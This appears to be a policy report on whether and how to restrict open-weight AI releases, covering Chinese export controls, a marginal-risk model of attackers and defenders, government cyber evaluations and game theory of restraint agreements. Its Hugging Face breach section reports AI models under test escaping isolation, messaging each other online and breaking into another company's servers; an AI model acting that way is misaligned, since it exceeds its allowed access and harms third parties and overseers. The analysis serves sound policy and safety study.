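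Most commercial use of Chinese models abroad would be unaffected. Offering a restricted model through a programming interface, app or website doesn't count as exporting it. Installing the model on computers outside China does count as exporting it, but a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The spokesperson promised further help for technology-sharing among WAICO members.

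The ministries also introduced an interim rule with immediate effect. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters of any listed technology must first register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The rule covers transfers of ownership, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, and foreign companies' takeovers of the technology's owner. It also applies to exports already under way. Registration informs the government but isn't a request for permission.

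### The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the interim rule took effect. The company calls it a "3T-class" model, so it is well above the 2-trillion-parameter threshold, and its score on the Artificial Analysis index would also put it in the top ten. Although Moonshot built the model from K3, the new weights had not been public, so the exemption for existing open technology would not have covered them.

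The weights were on Hugging Face within thirteen days of the announcement, according to TechNode. K3's weights had taken eleven days in July, before there was any rule, so the new requirement caused no visible delay.

It is unclear whether Moonshot registered the release. An open licence allows people abroad to use Chinese technology, so the rule applied on a plain reading. But the registration form has fields for a recipient and an expected value, which suit a private deal much better than a file that anyone can download.

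The catalogue doesn't appear to have been finalised by early December, three weeks after the consultation closed. Until it is, the automatic licence for open releases is only a proposal. The government tolerated the publication of K3.1 Pro, a very strong open model, after announcing the controls, but that doesn't show how it will treat the next one once it can refuse a licence.

### American proposals to restrict Chinese models

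The American debate has mostly been about keeping Chinese models out. In early 2025, soon after R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned imports of all AI models from China, including open ones, according to the legal journal Just Security. The release of Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, says independent evaluators had ranked K3 third among all model families on several combined benchmarks. By late July, people in Washington were discussing bans based on a model's country of origin and a requirement to label that origin.

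Either rule would need a definition of a Chinese model, and some models are hard to classify. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, combines a Chinese base model with a larger amount of Cursor's own training. If Composer 2 counts as Chinese, an import ban would cover an American company's main product. If it doesn't, companies could avoid the ban by retraining Chinese models. Labelling would be less disruptive, and it would have told Cursor's customers about the Chinese base model, which they had to find out about for themselves.

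A ban would also do little to stop dangerous uses by foreigners. American cloud companies would obey it, but a criminal abroad could still download the weights. It would mainly affect which companies earn money from American customers and how much American institutions depend on Chinese technology. Those may be legitimate aims, but they are different from limiting a dangerous capability.

Lawyers have raised other problems with restricting open weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.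 In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) was still asking what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether it could be implemented.

The United States has also pressured the developers themselves. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported the objection from China's commerce ministry on 21 October, five days after Announcement No. 48.

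### Safety, competition or bargaining?

The ministry's spokesperson gave safety as the first reason for the AI controls, and some of the listed items do target dangerous capabilities. China would ban exports of technology for generating and disguising malicious code, and would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. The spokesperson warned that criminals or other groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure.

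The rules for large models are harder to explain in this way. They depend on a model's size and rank, and a model can be large without being dangerous. Also, under the draft, a company that installs a restricted model for one foreign customer may need an ordinary licence, while a company that publishes the same model to the whole world gets an automatic one. A government concerned mainly with misuse would apply the stricter procedure to publication, because it is the hardest kind of export to reverse.

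The difference makes more sense if the aim is to keep valuable companies and technology under Chinese control. 荣智慧 describes the case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China, as an important influence on the policy. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The interim rule covers deals like this because it applies when a foreign company takes control of the owner of Chinese technology. An open release, by contrast, doesn't give any one competitor exclusive ownership.

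Bargaining is also a plausible motive. Draft controls are useful in negotiations because a government can tighten or relax them before they take effect. The announcement came shortly after Xi visited the United States, where the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warning that Washington might retaliate. The ministry denied that the rules were aimed at any country and called the revision routine. The timing is the main evidence for this motive, but the ministry had been discussing limits with companies since at least July.

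Analysts have disagreed about where the policy is heading. Two weeks before the announcement, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The CNAS commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* said the draft signalled a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke took a middle position in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models but was not doing so.

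Thorbecke's reading best fits the draft's text and the release of K3.1 Pro. Cheung and Wang had expected China to move towards tiered release, and the draft does sort technologies into prohibited, restricted and free. But the draft is more lenient than Chen Bing's proposal, which would require a security assessment before a frontier model is published. The ministries have so far proposed a licensing step and promised to approve open releases readily. They could make that step stricter later without designing a new system.

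Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models will lead the Chinese government to restrict their release, because the state already monitors online communication closely and running the best models takes expensive hardware. He finds it entirely possible that cyber threats to Chinese interests will lead it to do so. A serious attack on Chinese systems using a Chinese open model would probably make automatic licences difficult to defend, even to officials who value what openness has done for the country's AI companies.

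## Whom does withholding a model delay?

A ban on publishing a model prevents misuse only if the people who would misuse it can't get something similar elsewhere. The ban also delays people who would use the model for protection, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. The case for withholding therefore depends on how long each group would take to find a substitute, which could be a rival's release, stolen weights or a comparable model of their own.

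### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with other available tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues brought the idea into the debate about open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that risk assessments should compare an open model with its substitutes, and found that existing research was insufficient to do this for cyberattacks, biological weapons and several other kinds of misuse.

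Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year with existing tools, and 110 if a developer published a new model. The model's marginal risk is ten attacks a year, even if criminals use it in 60 of the 110. Counting all 60 would make the model look six times as harmful as it was.

One weakness of comparing a new model with existing tools is that those tools include earlier releases. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result wasn't substantially more dangerous than models people could already use. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the baseline for this comparison rises with each release. If ten releases in a row each raise the expected harm by 5%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%.

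### How long attackers and defenders wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the question of substitutes mathematically, using three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Defenders include many small organisations that lack those routes. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get.

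If a developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate S, and defenders at a rate D. When S is 0.95 a year, an attacker who is still searching has about a 0.95/365 chance of finding one on any given day, however long the search has lasted. The average wait is 1/0.95, or 1.05 years. Commey's baseline for D is 0.70 a year, which gives defenders an average wait of 1.43 years.

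The model gives less weight to access that comes later. Access at time t counts for e^(−rt) as much as access today, where r is the discount rate. At the baseline rate of 0.35, a day of access a year from now is worth about 70% of a day now. The cost of waiting follows in four steps:

- Someone who has the model from the start gets 1/r discounted years of access, or 2.86 at baseline.
- Someone who waits until time T gets e^(−rT)/r.
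- For a group that finds substitutes at rate x, the average value of e^(−rT) is ∫₀^∞ x·e^(−xt)·e^(−rt) dt = x/(x + r).
- Withholding therefore costs that group 1/r − x/(r(x + r)) = 1/(x + r) discounted years.

The attackers' advantage is the cost to defenders minus the cost to attackers:

1/(D + r) − 1/(S + r)

This difference is positive exactly when S is greater than D. At baseline it is 1/1.05 − 1/1.30 = 0.952 − 0.769, or about 0.18 discounted years. This is an average, and defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time (0.70 ÷ 1.65).

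The result doesn't show that publishing is better. If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year and defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing raises both to 100%, so it adds more for defenders. But opportunistic attackers may have had almost no other way to get the capability, so they would gain nearly all of it from publication. Publishing can also add more for attackers in general, as in one of Commey's examples, where S is 0.2 and D is 1.5, and publishing adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability after a year as to the defenders'.

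Nobody has measured S or D, and D probably varies a lot between defenders. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster as saying that some closed developers give special access to people who study defensive security, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

### When publishing does less harm than withholding

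As S rises, withholding prevents less, because more attackers get the capability anyway. Commey derives a threshold from a simplified version of the model, in which harm is proportional to attackers' access. Let G be the amount by which withholding beats publishing if sophisticated attackers have no other route, counting all benefits and harms. Let H be the total harm those attackers would do if they had the model from the start. Publishing becomes better when

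S > r × θ/(1 − θ), where θ = G/H

If G is half of H, the threshold is 0.35, which means an average wait of 2.9 years. If G is 80% of H, the threshold is 1.4, which means a wait of about eight and a half months. There is no threshold if opportunistic misuse is so harmful that G is at least as large as H, because withholding is then better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. There is also no threshold if G is negative, because publishing is then better even if those attackers can't find any substitutes.

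The full version of the model scores each of four policies by its benefits minus its harms, so the best policy is the one with the least negative score.

| Policy | What the developer does | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders early access, then publishes with safeguards | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded release | Publishes at once with default safeguards | −1.112 |
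| Controlled access | Keeps the weights private | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted release | Publishes at once with few safeguards | −1.955 |

Safeguards greatly affect the scores, even though sophisticated attackers can remove them in the model. In the baseline case, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective.

A defender-first window gives protection only if defenders deploy the model before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate M, attackers find substitutes at a rate S, and the window lasts w years, the chance of protection is M/(M + S) × (1 − e^(−(M + S)w)). The best window at baseline is 1.72 years, which gives protection about 72% of the time with Commey's M of 2.5. Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum allowed in the calculation.

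Open models' lag behind closed ones already gives some defenders a window of this kind. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for those with access to the best closed systems. At the same rates, a defender with that access would have a 50% chance of deploying in time with a lag of four months, and a 63% chance with seven months.

All of these inputs are illustrative values that Commey chose to show how the mechanisms compete. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs within plausible ranges. Safeguarded release came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower and in 32.3% when they were wider. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right.

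The tests are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access won 25.3% of the combinations when attackers' substitution rates were in the slowest quarter of their range, and 12.9% when they were in the fastest. The harm from opportunistic misuse had a bigger effect. Controlled access won 2.5% of combinations when that harm was in the lowest quarter of its range, and 38.2% when it was in the highest. A debate only about whether China or Russia could get a similar model anyway leaves out opportunistic misuse.

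### What changes when other suppliers hold back

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. In the model's terms, he thinks S is high whatever American companies do. This is a strong objection to one country acting alone, but an agreement among suppliers would change S.

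Withholding a model delays attackers more when other developers also withhold theirs. This is an inference from Commey's model, not a result in the paper. In the model, the rate at which a group obtains a substitute is the sum of the rates for each route to one. Suppose that the attackers' rate, S, is 0.95 per year, with 0.50 coming from other developers' open releases and 0.45 from theft, distillation and the attackers' own work. If the other developers also hold back, S falls to 0.45, and the attackers' average wait rises from 1.05 to 2.2 years.

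Whether other developers also withhold their models can change which choice is better. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and defenders' access stays the same. If one developer withholds alone, S is 0.95 and publishing is better. If the others withhold too, S is 0.45 and withholding is better.

But defenders use other developers' open releases too. If those releases also account for 0.50 of D, the agreement reduces D from 0.70 to 0.20, and defenders lose more than attackers do.

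| Arrangement | S | D | Access attackers lose (discounted years) | Access defenders lose (discounted years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer withholds alone | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Other developers also withhold | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.82 |
| Others withhold, and defenders get vetted access | 0.45 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

The last row assumes that closed developers quickly approve defenders for access. With these numbers, an agreement that only restricts publication increases the attackers' advantage from 0.18 to 0.57 discounted years, while one that also provides vetted access gives defenders the advantage. The split between routes is invented, but the reasoning holds for any split in which defenders depend on open releases more than attackers do. The calculation doesn't cover how an agreement would change each state's incentives.

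### What government tests show about substitutes

Whether one model can substitute for another depends on the task. Tests of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI suggest that it could replace the best closed models for some attacks but not for others.

ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon University benchmark behind the Chrome results, gives credit in stages, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker wants. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never took full control of the target, which the best closed models often did, so its entire score came from partial progress. An attacker who needed a working exploit for a modern browser would still have gained a lot from access to one of those closed models.

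K3 completed the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But a single success is weak evidence that the true rate is 10%. The simulation also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while real networks may have staff who notice failed attempts.

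The testers switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal with an ordinary account, K3 may therefore have been closer to the best available tool than the scores suggest. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests the two institutes could run, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

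Low prices make open models easier for opportunistic attackers to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Attacks that use cheap open models

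Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later warned, on 24 November, that attackers are using open models (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026; described in Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were taking software that security teams use to test their own defences and running it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

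These programs direct an AI model through an attack, keep track of what it has tried and decide when a person needs to step in. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that attackers use them with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. He described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only basic instructions. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a common type of database flaw.

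This is good evidence that attackers use open models, but weaker evidence about marginal risk. Attackers can also get capable models from illegal resellers, and the NCSC didn't say how many attacks used each source. If open models disappeared, some attackers would pay a reseller and others would give up. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The main change was that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This change can still do a great deal of harm, because an attacker who pays little for each attempt can try many more targets.

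The evidence also makes Commey's distinction between sophisticated and opportunistic attackers less clear. Artex, the most prominent of the attack programs, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. For now, such attacks are easy to detect, which helps defenders who are watching for them.

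Defenders have used AI too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a patch protects an organisation only after somebody installs it, and the attacks in the November warning relied on known weaknesses.

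David Chismon, one of the NCSC officials behind that warning, had explained in September why defenders may be slower to benefit from AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument. An attacker's program can check whether a break-in worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders lack such a clear signal and must work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the same disruption as an attack, so a person has to approve each action. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

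If Chismon is right, comparing how quickly defenders and attackers get a model makes publishing look better than it is. Commey tested this by adding a delay between publication and effective use. With the other inputs at baseline, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only when defenders started using the model effectively before sophisticated attackers did. Chismon's account suggests defenders usually aren't the first to do so.

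### Biological risk

There is less evidence about biological weapons than about hacking. Özcan and colleagues cite a forecast from the International AI Safety Report, a British-led review of the science, that future open models are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. Moderately skilled people have the fewest other routes to expert help, so an open release could help them the most.

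*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, provides some direct evidence. After they trained gpt-oss for harmful biological tasks, it still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3, though it may have been slightly better at biology than other open models of the time. This suggests that releasing it added little risk in August 2025. The result is weak evidence about later open models, many of which are far more capable. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests, and the joint British and American assessment of K3 covered only hacking.

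The argument from defence also seems weaker in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine takes months at best. Özcan and colleagues suggest closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make misuse harder whichever AI model someone used, but defenders don't need a frontier model's weights to do that. In Commey's analysis, withholding is the better choice if an attack would do much more harm than defenders could undo, even when some attackers have substitutes.

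### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, closed AI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Supporters and critics of open weights have both used the case.

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran them with reduced safeguards, and that an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got onto the internet through a shared software service and left one another messages there. Some of the test problems had no known solution, and the models searched other companies' systems for answers. On 10 July they found Hugging Face passwords that users had exposed publicly, and over the next two days they used previously unknown flaws to spread through several groups of its servers.

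Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days, and the analysis sent no stolen passwords or attack data outside the company.

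The case shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, reached real systems during security tests that summer. An open model was also useful to a defender in an emergency, when waiting for a provider's approval could have been harmful.

But OpenAI isolated the research model's weights, paused evaluation runs and tightened its controls, which a developer couldn't have done after publishing the weights. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

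Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this even though it was months behind the frontier, so a limit on only the most capable open models could still have let Hugging Face use it. How much open weights added is less clear, because nobody has compared GLM-5.2's analysis with what a closed model would have produced if its provider had allowed the work.

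### Irreversibility and the argument from defence

Dario Amodei objects to powerful open models mainly because nobody can recall them. A developer that withholds a model by mistake delays its benefits but can still publish it later, whereas a mistaken release lasts for as long as people keep copies. Waiting is therefore valuable when a model's abilities are uncertain, especially if new tools could later make the same weights more capable.

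Commey's model includes this as a one-off penalty, set at 0.38 for safeguarded release and zero for controlled access. If the penalty for safeguarded release rose to about 0.73 and nothing else changed, controlled access would overtake it, though the defender-first window would still beat both. The model can't settle the disagreement with Amodei, because the right figure depends mainly on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, which the model takes as given. Somebody who thinks a release has even a small chance of causing mass deaths would set the penalty far above 0.73.

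Nvidia argues the opposite. According to Axios, it says the risks of misuse are "not unique to open systems", and that defenders respond more slowly when speed matters most if they can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines. This argument depends on how much protection many independent defenders produce, and Commey's results are sensitive to that input. Safeguarded release came out best in 26.8% of combinations when the input was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 60.4% when it was in the highest. The Hugging Face case supports Nvidia's claim about speed, but one company with its own servers and AI specialists is a poor guide to what a small hospital could do.

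Some of the benefits to defenders don't require the developer to publish a model's weights. Commey suggests that a provider could let identified incident responders bypass its usual refusals in an emergency, or that an organisation could keep a vetted model on its own machines. Either would have helped Hugging Face. They would do less for a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software, because someone would first have to know that the volunteer needed access.

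## How does open release change the incentives to keep an agreement?

A limit on publishing powerful models delays attackers only if every developer able to publish one follows it. If ten developers keep their weights private for a year but an eleventh uploads its own, everyone gets much the same capability. Each company and government therefore has reason to ask whether its own restraint will achieve anything.

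### Weakest links

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Contributions usually add up, so if one country cuts its carbon emissions, the cuts help even if its neighbour makes none. But some public goods are only as large as the smallest contribution. The economist Scott Barrett discusses these weakest-link goods in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Eradicating a disease is one example, because a virus that survives in one country can spread back to all the others. Best-shot goods, such as the knowledge of how to make a vaccine, are the opposite, because one contributor can supply them to the whole world.

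Published weights are a best-shot good, since one developer's release can serve everybody. Keeping dangerous weights out of circulation is therefore close to a weakest-link good, because it depends mostly on the least restrained developer. Restraint by the other developers still has some effect, because models differ. If nine of ten developers hold back, the tenth may publish a weaker model than the others would have.

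In theory, free-riding, or leaving others to contribute, should be least common with weakest-link goods. A country that lets smallpox survive at home can't enjoy a world without smallpox. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experimental results that strongly support the theory.

Smallpox eradication still nearly failed. Barrett cites estimates that its benefits were 459 times its cost, yet countries' voluntary contributions were "miserly" and some poor countries couldn't afford their share of the work. A limit on open weights would be harder to maintain. Countries could stop vaccinating once smallpox was gone, but they would have to apply the limit to every new generation of models. Developers also profit from publishing weights, whereas no country made money from smallpox.

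Barrett distinguishes coordination games from prisoners' dilemmas, which look alike from outside. In a coordination game, a country will do its part once it knows the others are doing theirs. In a prisoners' dilemma, it would rather not do its part even then, although everyone would be better off if all of them did, so it needs a reward or a penalty. A *Book Review* (Anomaly, 2009) of Barrett's later *Why Cooperate?* adds that weakest-link goods give strong countries a reason to help weak ones, since a state that can't enforce the rules can ruin the effort for everyone.

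Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing bioterrorism, because they can't rely on others to stop an attack, and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Governments that expect somebody to publish a dangerous model may likewise spend on cyber defence and make little effort to negotiate a limit.

### Honest mistakes

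A limit can fail even if nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member acts only if they believe the action is good for everyone. Even if their estimates are right on average, the most optimistic member determines whether the action is taken.

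If N developers each have an independent probability p of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, that chance is 41% for five developers and 65% for ten. If the ten face a similar decision about the next generation of models, the chance of at least one mistaken release across both generations is 88%. Excessive caution does not offset this, because a developer that wrongly withholds a safe model can't stop the others from publishing theirs.

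Real developers' mistakes are correlated, because developers use many of the same tests and read each other's results. If all ten relied on one flawed test, the chance of a mistaken release would be only 10%, but if one happened, all ten would make the same mistake.

A developer can allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking why nobody else has released the model. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a member of a group of four should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. Developers can also vote. If five developers each have a 10% chance of error, following the majority instead of deciding alone cuts the chance of a mistaken release from 41% to under 1%. Obeying national law is less reliable, because the country with the most permissive law then decides.

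The same arithmetic applies to starting an agreement. If a treaty needs ten states to ratify it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 65% chance of failing.

Critics doubt that the unilateralist's curse is a good guide to behaviour. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw in every kind of agent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves found the historical record unclear, because many advances came from people who defied their peers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful defiance may be easier to remember. Their argument is stronger for model weights than for most actions, because a developer can't undo a release.

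### A game between two states

The following game shows how companies' and governments' own interests also affect restraint. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Two states each decide whether to let their developers publish the weights of models with a dangerous capability. If either does, the weights reach everyone and each state suffers harm worth 5. A second release adds no harm. A state gains 3 through adoption and influence if it releases alone, and 2 if both release. Each cell gives state A's result first.

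| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| A releases | −2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B holds back, A gets 0 by also holding back and −2 by releasing. If B releases, A gets −5 by holding back and −3 by releasing. Each state therefore does best by doing what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual release are both stable. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about alone, which makes this an assurance problem.

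Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. A's average payoff is −5(1 − p) if it holds back and −2p − 3(1 − p) if it releases, so holding back is better if p is above 50%. This condition is harder to meet with more states. With ten, if any one release does the full harm and the gains stay the same, a state needs to think that each of the other nine is about 93% likely to hold back for holding back to be better (0.93⁹ ≈ 0.52).

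Now suppose that a state gains 6 by releasing alone. If its rival holds back, it gets 6 − 5 = 1 by releasing, which is better than 0. Each state therefore releases regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with −3. This is a prisoners' dilemma, so assurance that the other state will hold back no longer helps.

The states might still keep the agreement if they face the same choice with each new generation of models. A state that breaks the agreement gains 1 in that round. If the other state then releases in every later round, the first state loses 3 each time. When each round counts for a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to 3d/(1 − d), which is at least 1 if d is 0.25 or more. So a state that cares even moderately about the future has reason to hold back. Publication helps because everyone can see a release, while secret training may go unnoticed.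 But retaliation can't undo the first release, and a state that expects the current generation of models to be decisive may not care about later rounds.

A company will release a model more readily than a state would, because most of the harm falls on other people. Commey models a private developer's aim as its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. In the game, the total harm is 5, so a company that gains 3 from releasing alone will publish if it bears less than 60% of the harm. A company that bears a tenth loses only 0.5. A state may therefore want restraint when its own developers don't, and would have to make them comply or pay for more of the harm. A small state that hosts a successful developer has a similar incentive to the company's, because most of the victims may live elsewhere.

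Commey adds that companies can be too restrictive. A developer that sells access to a closed model profits from withholding the weights and has little reason to consider what defenders lose without them.

### How the motives change the game

The reasons for open release affect how much a state or company gains when others hold back.

A follower that wants adoption gains more from releasing alone, perhaps 6 rather than 3. If its competitors stop publishing, its model becomes the best one available for download and attracts customers who would have chosen theirs. The follower therefore has more reason to break the agreement when the others keep it. Barrett describes a similar problem with pollution. When one group of countries cuts emissions, its industries' costs rise, and some polluting production moves to countries that haven't made cuts. Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 a day after the American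 order against Anthropic's models, which shows how quickly a follower can exploit a gap.

One such follower can make the whole agreement collapse. A state that would otherwise hold back gets −3 by releasing alongside the follower and −5 by standing aside, so it releases too. The follower needs more than 1 to make holding back worthwhile, and the other state would lose 3 without a deal. Both are therefore better off if the other state pays the follower between 1 and 3, on the condition that the follower holds back. Barrett notes that cooperation between very different countries often requires such payments. A penalty of more than 1 for releasing would also make the follower hold back.

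Companies that sell a complement to open models face a similar temptation. Nvidia benefits from a popular open model whoever publishes it, so it can leave much of the work to others as long as they keep publishing. If they stopped, releasing its own open model would do more to sell Nvidia's chips. A strong release probably also does more for a company's reputation when there are few others, because it attracts more attention.

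A state that releases mainly to answer a rival has less reason to release if the rival stops. The American government, for example, supports open models partly so that the world doesn't build on Chinese ones, and this reason would largely disappear if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Suppose such a state gains only 1 from releasing alone, and still gains 2 when its rival releases. It should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too, so two states like this could agree fairly easily.

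Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* warns that stopping American open releases would not slow China and would redirect users to Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. This is a good reason for the United States not to hold back alone. It has little bearing on a joint limit, because in the game, too, a state does better by releasing if its rival does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

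However, the two countries have different motives for publishing models. China's shortage of computing power, its interest in helping its chipmakers and its developers' need for foreign users would remain even if American companies published no models. Since Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, an agreement would probably have to change what they gain from publishing, as well as assure each government that the other is complying.

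### If closed leaders pause and open followers continue

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. Most of the companies involved keep their best models closed, so what open developers would do during a slowdown matters.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two competing firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

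What happens depends on λ, a measure of the risk the firms would face if they raced:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slowdown from a level start.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in the two-state game.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't.

In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, which is between them, so either outcome is possible.

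When the firms pace, the leader slows or stops while the follower catches up, and then they advance together at the speed of safety research. The leader accepts this because it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. If the follower never slows, the leader does worse by waiting. In the same example, a leader that waits for such a follower and then resumes racing gets a payoff of 0.3396. Racing throughout gives it 0.3448, which is only 1.5% more but enough to make it race.

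In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so it doesn't increase when the follower catches up. They don't consider open weights. If the follower publishes its weights, catching up also gives everyone access to the leader's level of capability. A pause by closed developers could therefore delay more advanced systems without slowing the spread of existing capabilities.

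This report's own simple calculation assumes that a follower working at its usual speed closes one month of the gap for each month the leaders pause. A seven-month lead would then disappear after a seven-month pause.

| Followers' speed during the pause | Lead after 3 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 4 months | None | Followers 5 months ahead |
| Half speed | 5.5 months | 3.5 months | 1 month |
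| Slows in proportion to the remaining lead | 4.6 months | 2.6 months | 1.3 months |

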